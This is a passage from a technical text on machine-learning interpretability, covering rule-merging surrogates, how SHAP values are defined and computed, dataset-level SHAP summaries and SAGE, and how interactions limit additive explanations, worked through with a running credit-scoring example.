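Merging the rules with GLocalX made them more faithful to all eight black boxes and left only a tiny fraction of them. Compared with an ordinary global surrogate, a tree of depth four, GLocalX was better only in size. Its fidelity was higher than the tree's for four black boxes and lower for the other four.

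Some of the fidelity scores may also be high largely because one class is common. For each of the three black boxes trained on Adult, the unmerged rules had the same fidelity as a version of GLocalX that worked without the original data. That would happen if both predicted the majority class for nearly everyone. If so, a rule that ignored its inputs would score between 0.85 and 0.88.

CFIRE (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent method that can start from LIME coefficients, SHAP values or integrated gradients. It uses them only to find groups of features that are often important together. For each group, it takes the inputs of one class that share those important features and draws the smallest box around them. If the box contains too many inputs of other classes, a decision tree divides it. CFIRE then greedily selects boxes until they cover the class. Since the boxes come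 from f's outputs on many inputs, CFIRE is a global surrogate that uses local explanations to choose its features.

Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets, so that the results did not depend on a single model. When both methods used the same number of rules, CFIRE had a higher average score than Anchors on 13 datasets, though on five of them the difference was within the variation between networks. Without a limit on rules, Anchors scored higher on eight datasets, using up to three times as many rules as CFIRE.

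Their example of a network that predicts blood donation shows both problems of assignment. CFIRE produced two rules:

- No donation, if the person has given between 250 and 4,250 cc of blood in total.
- Donation, if the person last gave between one and four months ago and has given between 1,250 and 8,500 cc in total.

Someone who last gave blood three months ago and has given 2,000 cc satisfies both rules. CFIRE resolves such conflicts as GLocalX does, by using the more accurate rule. Someone who last gave six months ago and has given 5,000 cc satisfies neither rule and gets no answer. CFIRE's rules had a precision of 0.933 where they applied, against 0.893 for the five rules from Anchors. But CFIRE's F1 score, which also counts inputs left without an answer, was 0.835, against 0.893 for Anchors.

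*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) applies the same approach to a simple kind of graph network, which classifies items partly by their links to other items. Its local explanations are stronger than LIME's because each one identifies features that are provably sufficient for the prediction. On PubMed, a network of medical papers that cite one another, 31 merged rules agreed with the model on 99.9 percent of test papers, while an earlier method agreed on 69.7 percent with 153 rules. On Cora, a similar network of computer science papers, 77 merged rules agreed on 90.7 percent, while the earlier method agreed on 78.6 percent with 318. However, the guarantee of sufficiency does not carry over from the local explanations to the merged rules.

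## How SHAP values are computed and summarised across a dataset

Like LIME, SHAP explains one prediction at a time, so describing the whole model again requires combining explanations. LIME's coefficients come from a surrogate that can be wrong even about the applicant it explains, but an applicant's SHAP values always add up to the difference between that applicant's score and the average score. Whether this property makes SHAP values a better basis for a global explanation depends on what each value means, which depends on how SHAP treats a feature as unknown.

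### The value function and the Shapley formula

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members, given what every smaller team would have won. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on his formula. The features are the players and the model's output for one input is the prize. The formula needs a number v(S) for every subset S of the features, which stands for the score the model would give if it knew only the features in S. Few models can run with inputs missing, so v(S) is an average over the values that the unknown features might take. There are two common ways to average:

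observational: v(S) = average of f over inputs that share x's values for the features in S

interventional: v(S) = average of f over the whole dataset, after overwriting the features in S with x's values

For a 19-year-old applicant, when S contains only age, the observational average covers other 19-year-olds. The interventional average sets everybody's age to 19, including people with thirty years at the same employer, so it runs f on the extended support, which includes impossible applicants. The observational version avoids these applicants but can credit a feature that f never uses. If f uses only income, and rent rises exactly in step with income, each feature reveals the other, so the observational version splits the credit equally between them, while the interventional version gives rent none.

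Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the observational version, but their main algorithm samples the unknown features independently of the known ones. Kumar and colleagues (2020) therefore class that algorithm as interventional in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

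Given v, the SHAP value of feature i is the average change in v when i becomes known, over all the orders in which the d features could become known:

φi = sum over subsets S without i of [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S and i) − v(S))

Lundberg and Lee justify this formula with a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that add one amount per feature, only the Shapley values have three properties. They sum to the model's output minus its average output (local accuracy). A feature that is absent from the input gets zero (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every subset, that feature's value does not fall (consistency). But the theorem assumes that the value function v has already been chosen. Income and rent have different SHAP values under the observational and interventional versions of v, and each set of values is the unique solution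 for its version.

### SHAP values of the running function

For f = x1 + x2 + 3·x1·x2, the features are independent, so both versions of v agree. The average score is zero. If only x1 is known, x2 and the product average out and v is x1. If only x2 is known, v is x2, and if both are known, v is f. There are two possible orders. When x1 comes first it adds x1, and when it comes second it adds f − x2 = x1 + 3·x1·x2. The average of the two is

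φ1 = x1 + 1.5·x1·x2

and by symmetry φ2 = x2 + 1.5·x1·x2. The two sum to f, and each feature has received half of the interaction.

| Applicant | Score | φ1 | φ2 | Slope on x1 | Slope on x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.75 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | −0.75 | 0.125 | −0.875 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (−0.75, −0.75) | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −1.25 | −1.25 |

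In the last row, SHAP does better than LIME with its default bins, which gave both features negative coefficients although the model approves this applicant. Both SHAP values are positive, and they add up to the score. But the applicant cannot use them to decide what to change, because raising either feature a little would lower the score. The SHAP values are more misleading for the applicant at (−0.5, −0.5), who could read two negative values as advice to raise both features, although small increases would lower the score.

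A SHAP value compares the applicant with the average, while a slope describes the effect of a small change from the applicant's current position. The two differ even for a linear model with independent features. Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value in that case is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for income, however large the coefficient for income is.

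The usual global score for a feature is its mean absolute SHAP value. Here φ1 = x1 · (1 + 1.5·x2). The mean absolute value of x1 is 1/2. The factor in brackets is spread evenly between −0.5 and 2.5, so its mean absolute value is 13/12. The product, 13/24 or about 0.54, is the mean absolute SHAP value for each feature.

### KernelSHAP

With d features there are 2^d subsets, which is 1,024 for ten features and about 10^15 for fifty. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic algorithm, avoids calculating v for all of them by turning the problem into a regression. It represents each subset by a row of ones and zeros, one for a known feature and zero for an unknown one, and fits a linear formula to the values of v. The weight on a subset of size s is

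π(s) = (d − 1) / (number of subsets of size s × s × (d − s))

The weight is infinite for the empty subset and for the full one, so the formula has to match the average score and the applicant's own score exactly. For the applicant at (0.5, 0.5), the whole regression has four rows:

| Known features | v | Weight | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
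| x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Both | 1.75 | infinite | 1.75 |

The interaction adds 0.75 only when both features are known. A formula with one amount per feature cannot reproduce that, so the regression puts half of the 0.75 on each feature. This gives the correct Shapley values, even though the formula is wrong by 0.375 in both middle rows.

In practice, KernelSHAP fits its regression to a sample of the feature subsets. Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, stress that the regression is guaranteed to give exact Shapley values only when it includes every subset. Even with sampling, regression works better than averaging over random feature orders. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), which presented an early version of the idea, regression gave much more accurate estimates for a decision tree over ten features and for another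 that used three of 100 features.

Later estimators approximate the Shapley values more accurately, without changing what the values mean. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, replace the linear formula with a polynomial that has terms for groups of features, then divide each term equally among the features in its group. This recovers the Shapley values and needs fewer samples for the same accuracy. They also explain why an older technique, sampling each subset together with its complement, works well. With this pairing, KernelSHAP gives exactly the estimates that PolySHAP would give with all pairwise terms, without fitting those terms. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes the Shapley values geometrically as the projection of v onto linear functions with the correct total, while a polynomial regression projects v onto a larger space.

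### Why the regression is not a local fit

Lundberg and Lee presented KernelSHAP as LIME with a different kernel and no complexity penalty. The kernel matters. If LIME's default weights replaced those in the table, both coefficients would be 0.96 and the formula would give the applicant a score of 1.64 instead of the model's 1.75. But *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) shows that SHAP values depend on the input's coordinates and not on its neighbourhood, so they do not approximate f near the input.

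Both descriptions are correct, because the regression approximates v, not f. Its rows are subsets of features, and the value for "x1 known" is an average over every possible x2, near or far. A row with few known features is not close to the applicant, and KernelSHAP does not reduce its weight for that reason. With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a subset with one known feature the same weight as a subset with nine, and 70 times the weight of a subset with five. LIME's kernel would give the most weight to the subset with nine.

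In the running example, a change to the model can reverse its local slopes without changing an applicant's SHAP values. Suppose the supplier subtracts 5·(x1 − 0.5) + 5·(x2 − 0.5) from the model in the quarter of the square where both features are positive. The score at (0.5, 0.5) is still 1.75, but both slopes there go from 2.5 to −2.5, and the best linear surrogate for the quarter changes from 2.5·x1 + 2.5·x2 − 0.75 to −2.5·x1 − 2.5·x2 + 4.25. The subtracted amount averages to zero over the quarter and along the horizontal and vertical lines through its centre, so all four values of v in the table stay the same and this applicant's SHAP values remain 0.875 and 0.875.

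"Local" means different things for LIME and SHAP. LIME is local because it describes the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood around an input, even if it does so poorly, whereas SHAP is local only in that its values belong to one input. This difference is not a defect in SHAP, which is used to answer a different question.

### TreeSHAP

For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates the values one leaf at a time, without sampling subsets. A leaf's contribution to v(S) is its output multiplied by one factor for each feature tested on the path to it. If the feature is known, the factor is one when the applicant's value leads towards the leaf and zero otherwise. If it is unknown, the factor is the share of training cases that went that way. Because each contribution is a product, TreeSHAP can apply the Shapley formula without listing the subsets, then add the results over leaves and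 trees. The computing time grows with trees × leaves × depth². For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six, that is about 2.3 million steps per applicant.

This is the path-dependent variant, and its exactness needs a qualification. Suppose a tree returns 1 if an applicant has both high income and high savings and 0 otherwise. In the training data, 45 percent of people have both, 45 percent have neither, and 5 percent have each one alone. Two trees can express the same rule, one testing income first and the other savings first. For an applicant with both, the SHAP values are:

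| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, income tested first | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Path-dependent, savings tested first | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.275 | 0.275 |

When only savings are known, the first tree sends half of the weight down each income branch because half of all applicants have high income, which gives v = 0.5. But 90 percent of applicants with high savings have high income, so the observational value is 0.9. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) gives a similar counterexample to the original claim that the algorithm computes the conditional average. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) even gives two trees with identical predictions whose path-dependent values for the same feature have opposite signs.

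TreeSHAP also has an interventional variant, which averages over a background dataset, typically of 100 to 1,000 rows. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that this variant depends only on the model's output, not on how its trees are arranged. This makes it the better choice for explaining the function f itself, but many people don't use it because it is slower. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, describe path-dependent SHAP as the most widely used variant in practice. Their faster algorithm for it has replaced the old one in XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles. On 12 benchmarks, the new algorithm ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors.

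The bank in the running example cannot use TreeSHAP on a model whose workings are secret. It could train a tree ensemble to imitate the model and run TreeSHAP on that, a practice Wettenstein and colleagues recently reported. The SHAP values are then exact for the surrogate, but how well they describe f depends on the surrogate's fidelity.

### Combining explanations across a dataset

Speed made it practical to explain every prediction in a large dataset, and Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, built a set of global tools on this. Their central claim is that combining many local explanations can represent a model's global structure while staying faithful to the model at each input. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2020 as *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020). It applies the tools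 to tree ensembles trained on three medical datasets:

| Dataset | Size | Features | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health survey | 14,407 people | 79 | Death over 20 years of follow-up |
| Chronic kidney disease | 3,939 patients, 10,745 visits | 333 | Kidney failure within four years |
| Hospital records | 147,000 procedures | 2,185 | Duration of the procedure |

The simplest summary is a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values. The length of each bar combines how large a feature's effect is with how common it is. A feature that moves everybody's score by 0.1 has the same bar length as one that moves the score of one person in a hundred by 10. Lundberg and colleagues also draw a beeswarm plot, which gives each feature a row and each person a dot in that row. The dot's position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. In the mortality model,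 many laboratory measurements had a long tail of dots on the right and none on the left. Extreme results on these tests could raise a person's predicted risk a great deal, but no result could lower it much. This pattern was not visible in the bar chart because such results are rare.

For the function in the running example, the two bars would be equal. The dots for x1 would stretch from −2.5 to 2.5, with high values of x1 mostly on the right. For the sixth of applicants with x2 below −2/3, high values of x1 would be on the left.

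A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If the feature had the same effect in every case, the dots would form a clean curve, so vertical spread is a sign of interaction with other features. At x1 = 0.5, the running function's dots range from −0.25 to 1.25. Lundberg and colleagues plotted systolic blood pressure in the mortality model, coloured the dots by age, and found that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

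SHAP interaction values separate that spread from the rest of a feature's effect. They split each prediction into a table with a row and a column for every feature. The diagonal holds what each feature contributes apart from its pairwise interactions. For the running function, the diagonal holds x1 and x2, and each of the other two cells holds 1.5·x1·x2. In the mortality model, the interaction between age and sex showed that the extra risk of being male peaked at around age 60. In the kidney model, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen was also high, which fits other evidence that inflammation speeds up the loss of kidney function. These findings describe the models and only suggest hypotheses about patients, because a model can contain interactions that are absent from the disease.

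### Monitoring and clustering

For the hospital data, Lundberg and colleagues explained the model's loss, which is its error on each procedure once the true duration is known. A negative value means that a feature reduced the error. They trained the model on the first year of data, simulated its use over the next three, and plotted each feature's contribution to the loss over time. As a test, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap was not apparent in the model's overall loss, but the plot for room 6 changed visibly when the swap began.

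The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had planted. The feature for general anaesthesia briefly increased the model's error, which the hospital traced to a configuration fault in its records system. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, was useful at first but gradually became harmful as new technology and staffing changed how long the treatment took. This is some of the best practical evidence for combining local explanations. They suit monitoring because the task is to identify the feature behind a change, not to predict what the model will do. Monitoring this way requires true outcomes, which are available within hours in a hospital but may take years in other settings, such as banking.

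The last tool groups people by their SHAP values instead of their features. All SHAP values are in the units of the model's output, so there is no need to choose a conversion between, say, years of age and points of blood pressure. In the kidney data, the two main directions of variation separated two groups of patients, those whose risk came from blood measurements and those whose risk came from urine measurements. A doctor could use this division.

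People in the same group have similar reasons for their scores, but the model may respond quite differently to a change in their features. In the running example, the applicants at (−0.75, −0.75) and (0.083, 0.083) both have a SHAP value of 0.094 for each feature, so any clustering by explanation would put them together. The slope in each feature is −1.25 for the first applicant and +1.25 for the second, so a small rise in either feature lowers the first applicant's score and raises the second's.

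### The feature-selection test

Because the medical examples have no known right answer, Lundberg and colleagues simulated data in which only some features affected the outcome, with strong three-way interactions among them. They trained either a single tree or an ensemble of ten trees and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. They compared this ranking with rankings by gain, the total reduction in training error from splits on a feature, and by permutation, the rise in error after shuffling a feature's values. Mean absolute SHAP placed more of the features that affected the outcome near the top, whether the interactions were products or minimums.

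This supports using mean absolute SHAP to choose features. However, the simulated features were independent, so the two value functions were identical and no impossible combinations of features arose.

### What an exact sum guarantees

In this work, "faithful to the model" has the precise and fairly narrow meaning that, at each explained input x, the SHAP values and the average score add up to f(x). This holds because the calculation runs f on x, and v with all features known is f(x). A crude method that ran f and gave each feature an equal share of the result would also add up exactly. The exact sum therefore shows that the explanation accounts for all of this one score, but not that the division among features is informative. That depends on the value function and the other properties.

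A person who wants to predict f for a new applicant cannot get that applicant's SHAP values without running f, so they have only the plots to work from. For an applicant at (0.5, −0.9), the dots at x1 = 0.5 on the first dependence plot average 0.5, and the dots at x2 = −0.9 on the second average −0.9. Adding these averages gives a prediction of −0.4, but the true score is −1.75. Over the whole square, this method gives x1 + x2, which is the global linear surrogate again, with an R² of 0.40, even though every explanation behind the plots is exact.

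A reader can do better by using the colours. If the dots on the plot for x1 are coloured by x2, the reader can find dots near both values and read off −0.175. Doing the same on the other plot gives −1.575, and the two add up to the correct total. This recovers everything when the model has two features, but with 50, the colour shows only one of the 49 other features that might matter. The interaction values cover all pairs, but there are 1,225 of them to look through. Lundberg and colleagues used their plots successfully to find effects and faults, but did not measure how well a reader could predict the model's output from them.

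### SAGE

Mean absolute SHAP measures how far a feature moves the predictions, and a feature can move them in the wrong direction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a global score that takes account of this. SAGE, short for "Shapley additive global importance", applies the Shapley formula once, to the model's performance over the whole dataset:

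v(S) = average loss when predicting the mean − average loss when f knows only the features in S

Each feature's SAGE value is its share of the total reduction in loss. It equals the average of the feature's SHAP values for the loss on individual cases, with the sign set so that helpful features have positive values. This connects SAGE to the monitoring plots.

Suppose the running function is a perfect model of repayment and the loss is squared error. Knowing one feature lowers the error from 5/3 to 4/3, and knowing both lowers it to 0, so each feature has a SAGE value of 5/6. Now suppose actual repayment follows x1 + x2, so the interaction exists only in the model. Predicting the average for everybody then gives an error of 2/3. Knowing one feature lowers this to 1/3, but knowing both raises it to 1, so each SAGE value falls to −1/6. Mean absolute SHAP is 0.54 in both cases because it depends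 only on f and the inputs.

Covert and colleagues estimate SAGE directly by sampling cases and orders of features together. Explaining every case and averaging the results took between 100 and 10,000 times as many runs of the model. To test the scores, they retrained models on several thousand subsets of features for each of five datasets, and correlated each model's performance with the total importance of its features. SAGE was best or nearly best on all five, with correlations from 0.99 on a bank's marketing data to 0.49 on handwritten digits, but a much simpler permutation test came within about 0.003 of SAGE every time. They did not include mean absolute SHAP in this comparison, so the case for using SAGE instead rests more on its definition than on the experiment. SAGE values also revealed corrupted features in the marketing data when Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one or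 recorded the length of calls in the wrong units.

The choice of value function also affects SAGE. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the observational version, which can assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use. They note that this may sometimes be desirable. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats it as a flaw, and adds that when most features receive some importance, the list becomes too long to be useful. In practice, the SAGE algorithm samples unknown features independently of the known ones, which gives an unused feature zero importance but again runs the model on the extended support.

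SAGE values form a kind of surrogate that predicts how well the model would perform with a given subset of features. Its input is a list of features, not their values, so its output is the same for every applicant.

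## What SHAP summaries lose when features interact

Every SHAP value for the running function was exact, but adding up the average heights of the dots on the dependence plots gave x1 + x2, which fits the function with an R² of 0.40. Summarizing any model this way loses some information if its features interact. The size of the loss depends on how much of the model's variation comes from interactions, and a decomposition from statistics makes this relationship precise.

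### The functional ANOVA decomposition

Functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance") writes a model as a sum of its average, its main effects and its interactions:

f(x) = f0 + (a term for each feature) + (a term for each pair) + (a term for each triple) + …

The terms come from the value function v, the average score when only some features are known. A feature's main effect is what knowing that feature adds to the overall average f0, and a pair's interaction is what knowing both features adds beyond their main effects:

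fi = v(i) − f0

fij = v(i and j) − fi − fj − f0

Larger groups follow the same pattern. For f = x1 + x2 + 3·x1·x2, the decomposition returns the three terms of the formula. When features are independent, each term averages to zero over any one of its own features, and no two terms are correlated. The variance of f is then the sum of the variances of its terms, which here is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 5/3.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the SHAP value of feature i is

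φi = fi + 1/2 · (pair terms that include i) + 1/3 · (triple terms that include i) + …

SHAP thus divides every interaction equally among the features in it. This formula, already known in game theory, directly gives φ1 = x1 + 1.5·x1·x2.

Splitting an interaction equally between two features can make one of them look irrelevant when it isn't. For every applicant with x2 = −2/3, half of the interaction equals −x1, which cancels the main effect. Their SHAP value for x1 is therefore zero, yet raising x1 by 0.1 lowers their score by 0.1.

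### What averaging removes

Suppose a reader draws a curve through the middle of each dependence plot, at the average SHAP value for each value of the feature. If the features are independent, every interaction averages to zero along the way and only the main effect fi remains. Adding up the curves and the average score gives

f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fd(xd)

This formula misses the interactions and nothing else, so its fidelity is

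R² = (variance of the main effects) / (variance of f)

For the running example, this R² is (2/3) / (5/3) = 0.40. The best linear surrogate has the same R² only because both main effects are linear. SHAP curves do better than a linear surrogate when main effects are nonlinear, as in Eshbaugh's example of x·sin(x).

No other sum of one-feature curves can improve on this R², since the interactions are uncorrelated with any function of a single feature. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) gives the general rule that, when features are independent, the error of the best additive model is the total variance of the terms it leaves out. The averaged SHAP plots are therefore the best additive surrogate. But the bank could get the same surrogate by fitting an additive model to f directly, without calculating any SHAP values.

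The vertical spread of the dots reveals interactions but understates their size. SHAP divides an interaction equally among the k features involved, so each feature's plot shows only 1/k² of the interaction's variance, or a quarter when there are two features. On the plot for x1, the curve accounts for 57 percent of the variance of the dots, while the curves together account for only 40 percent of the variance of f. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, likewise note that high-order interactions cause less scatter in SHAP plots than in plots of the model's own predictions.

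The rule that approves an applicant when an odd number of 20 features are "yes" is an extreme case because it consists of a single 20-way interaction. Every feature has a SHAP value of +0.025 for each approved applicant and −0.025 for each refused one, whether the applicant's answer is "yes" or "no". All 20 averaged curves are flat, and the dots are so close to them that a reader might think the model hardly uses its inputs.

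Bar charts of mean absolute SHAP values lose more information. The running function and the additive model 13/12·x1 + 13/12·x2 both have a mean absolute SHAP value of 13/24 for each feature, so their bar charts are identical, but their decisions differ for 20.5 percent of applicants. Enouen and Liu also criticise beeswarm plots for flattening each feature's curve into a single row, which leaves only the colours to show its shape. This is a particular problem for effects that rise and fall repeatedly, even when features don't interact.

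### Models that SHAP describes completely

None of these losses from averaging occur when a model has no interactions. A generalized additive model (GAM) of order n is a sum of terms that each involve at most n features, so an order-1 GAM has no interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that interventional SHAP values recover the curves of any order-1 GAM, apart from constants, even when features depend on one another. Observational SHAP values do so if the features are independent.

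They tested the theorem on a GAM that predicts whether Californians commute for more than 20 minutes. They ran the standard KernelSHAP software on it and plotted the SHAP values for one feature. The points lay almost exactly on the GAM's own curve, including its abrupt steps, so KernelSHAP's approximations caused little error here.

They define n-Shapley values to describe models with interactions. These values assign an amount to every group of up to n features. With n = 1 they are ordinary SHAP values, and with n = 2 they are the SHAP interaction values that Lundberg and colleagues used. With n equal to the number of features, they are the full functional ANOVA decomposition. The recovery theorem extends to every n, so n-Shapley values recover any GAM of order n, and n = 2 is enough for the running function.

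Bordt and von Luxburg illustrated this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each case based on the most similar training cases. The classifier used ten features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the ordinary SHAP plot for age, the dots were widely scattered. As n rose from 1 to 10, more interactions got their own terms, and the dots gradually formed a clean curve.

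They also measured how much interaction common classifiers contain, by averaging the number of features per term and giving larger terms more weight:

degree of interaction = average of (sum of |S| · |fS|) / average of (sum of |fS|)

|S| is the number of features in a term and |fS| is the term's absolute size. A model with only main effects scores 1, and the running function scores 2.5/1.75 = 1.43. The experiment compared a GAM, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on four datasets with at most ten features. The GAM was fairly accurate on all four, though on the more complex datasets some model with interactions was usually slightly better. The degree of interaction varied widely between classifiers and did not reliably predict accuracy. The nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, had a very high degree of interaction but was often less accurate than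 the GAM.

Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a high degree of interaction does not make a model hard to explain by other means. For example, a person can understand a nearest-neighbour classifier by looking at the neighbours it used. The odd-number rule is another example, and it has the highest possible degree of interaction for 20 features.

### Checking whether an additive model is enough

Enouen and Liu prove a converse to the recovery theorem. They consider a model from a known class, given its SHAP values at one input and at all inputs that differ from it in a single feature. These values are enough to answer every yes-or-no question about the model if and only if the class contains no interactions.

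The running function f shows why SHAP summaries fail when features interact. If we start from the average applicant, at (0, 0), and vary one feature while the other stays at 0, the product x1·x2 is always zero, so f and x1 + x2 have the same SHAP values. At (−0.75, −0.75), however, f gives a score of 0.19, which means approval, while x1 + x2 gives −1.5, which means refusal. We therefore can't tell from those SHAP values which decision the bank will make.

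The theorem guarantees only that SHAP fails on some question, which may not be one the user cares about. It also depends on restricting the evidence, since someone with SHAP values for every possible input could add them up and recover f.

Enouen and Liu draw a practical test from the theorem. The user trains a GAM with one curve per feature on the same data. If it easily matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, the user can generally trust SHAP explanations on that dataset. If it cannot, either the GAM needs better training or more terms, or SHAP is probably too simple for the model. They tried the test on hourly bicycle hire, on the tree species that cover plots of land in Colorado, and on photographs of birds:

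| Task | Black box | One-feature GAM | GAM with interactions | Largest group in a term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hire (R²) | 0.934 | 0.826 | 0.938 | 3 features |
| Tree species (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% | 5 features |
| Bird species (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% | 3 × 3 image patches |
| Bird families (accuracy) | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% | 3 × 3 image patches |

On the two tabular datasets, the one-feature GAM falls short, but adding a modest number of interactions makes up the difference. The bicycle model used 20 of the 377 possible groups of up to three features. Its most important interaction was between the hour and whether it was a working day, because commuters hire bicycles at rush hour and other people hire them in the afternoon. The tree species model used 50 of 1,023 groups.

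For the photographs, Enouen and Liu restricted an image network so that its output was a sum over small patches. Using blocks of 2 × 2 patches raised accuracy in identifying species from 33.2 to 45.8 percent, but 3 × 3 blocks added only one more percentage point. The original network apparently relies on interactions between distant patches or among many patches. Enouen and Liu conclude that SHAP oversimplifies this network and in some sense discards at least 20 percentage points of accuracy. They accept that a better-designed additive model might narrow the gap. A person would lose this accuracy only by using the SHAP values as a rule for classifying new photographs.

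INSTASHAP trains GAMs with interaction terms so that SHAP values can be computed directly from their terms. During training, it hides random sets of features and switches off every term that involves a hidden one. This pushes each term towards its own ANOVA component. Dividing each term equally among its features then gives the SHAP values in a single pass. On simulated data with ten features, its estimates were closer to the true SHAP values than those of FastSHAP, which trains a network to predict SHAP values without this additive structure.

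### What the check misses

Every figure in the table measures accuracy against real outcomes, but two equally accurate models can still make different predictions. On the bicycle data, if the variance of the network's predictions is 93 percent of the variance of real demand, the accuracies guarantee only that the GAM with interactions reproduces those predictions with an R² of at least 0.73. The true R² is probably much higher, because both models miss the same unpredictable part of demand, but comparing accuracies does not prove this.

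A black box with strong interactions can pass the accuracy test if those interactions are mistakes. If actual repayment follows x1 + x2, a GAM predicts it perfectly and is more accurate than the running example's function, although interactions make up 60 percent of that function's variance. In practice, Bordt and von Luxburg's nearest-neighbour classifiers had many interactions and were often less accurate than a GAM. Fitting the GAM to the black box's predictions instead of the actual outcomes avoids this error, because it measures the fidelity of an additive surrogate.

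Because that fidelity is an average, it can be high even when the surrogate is wrong about a small group. If a score rises with income for 99 percent of applicants and falls at the same rate for the other 1 percent, and the two groups have similar incomes, the best additive surrogate still has an R² of 0.96.

Even after a pass, observational SHAP values can be hard to read when features are correlated. If the model is x1 + x2 and the features have a correlation of 0.8, Bordt and von Luxburg's formula gives x1 a SHAP value of 1.4·x1 − 0.4·x2. The dots scatter as if the features interacted, even though the model is additive.

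When the check fails, the GAM's training may be at fault rather than the black box. The bank can avoid this ambiguity by estimating interactions directly from the black box. Herbinger and colleagues describe an older measure, the H-statistic, which estimates the share of a model's variance that comes from one feature's interactions with all the others. It is 0.6 for either feature of the running function. Computing it requires only queries to f, but it measures only the strength of the interactions, not their form.

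There is also less reason to use SHAP after a clear pass, because the additive model is already a readable global surrogate. Enouen and Liu see their bicycle results as support for training an interpretable model from the start when it is just as accurate.

### Adding interaction terms

The most direct remedy is to show the interactions. In the running example, adding one pair term to the two curves raises R² from 0.40 to 1. With ten features, showing every pair takes 45 extra plots, and showing every triple takes another 120. Showing only the strongest interactions reduces the number of plots, as it did for the bicycle data, but the user has to find those interactions first.

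If the explanation stops at pairs and the model contains larger interactions, the leftovers have to go somewhere. Enouen and Liu tabulate how the competing indices distribute them. Suppose three features have no effect singly or in pairs but together raise a score by 6:

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 2 | – | – |
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | −1 | 3 | – |
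| Shapley–Taylor index, order 2 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Full decomposition | 0 | 0 | 6 |

All four add up to 6. The middle two methods disagree about the same prediction, and a reader of the n-Shapley values could conclude that each feature lowers the score by itself, although none has a main effect. The two methods would agree if the model had no interactions above the chosen order, because the recovery theorem covers both indices.

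Higher-order interactions also take more computation. Bordt and von Luxburg evaluate v for every subset of features, which is infeasible with 50 features. For tree ensembles, the simplest algorithm in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) also loops over every subset. But a tree contributes to a term only if it uses all of that term's features, so ensembles of small trees cannot contain interactions among many features.

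Sampling error is another limit, because each v is an average over a finite number of cases. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with chessboard functions, which switch between 0 and 1 along k features and consist of one k-way interaction. Using between 100 and a million cases for each average, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractical number of cases. With too few cases, the estimates also contained smaller interactions that did not exist. This also happened with a nearest-neighbour classifier of commuting times, where some apparent interactions among four or five features vanished when the number of cases rose from 500 to 5,000.

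### Splitting the input space into regions

The alternative is to draw one curve per feature within each group of inputs. Herbinger and colleagues' method, GADGET, chooses the groups with a decision tree. For each possible split, it measures how far individual effects, such as SHAP values, vary around their average curve on each side. It adds up this variation over the features of interest, picks the split that leaves the least, and repeats the process inside each group. Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits remove the variation entirely if the tree is allowed to split on every feature involved in the interactions.

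The main example for GADGET has three independent features between −1 and 1. The outcome is 3·x1 + x3 when x3 is positive and −3·x1 + x3 otherwise, plus noise. For a small neural network trained on 500 cases, the average curve for x1 was nearly flat, as if x1 had no effect. GADGET split the data once, at x3 = −0.003, which removed 99 percent of the variation in the three features' effects. In the underlying formula, main effects account for 10 percent of the variance, so the split raises the R² of the summed curves from 0.10 to about 1.

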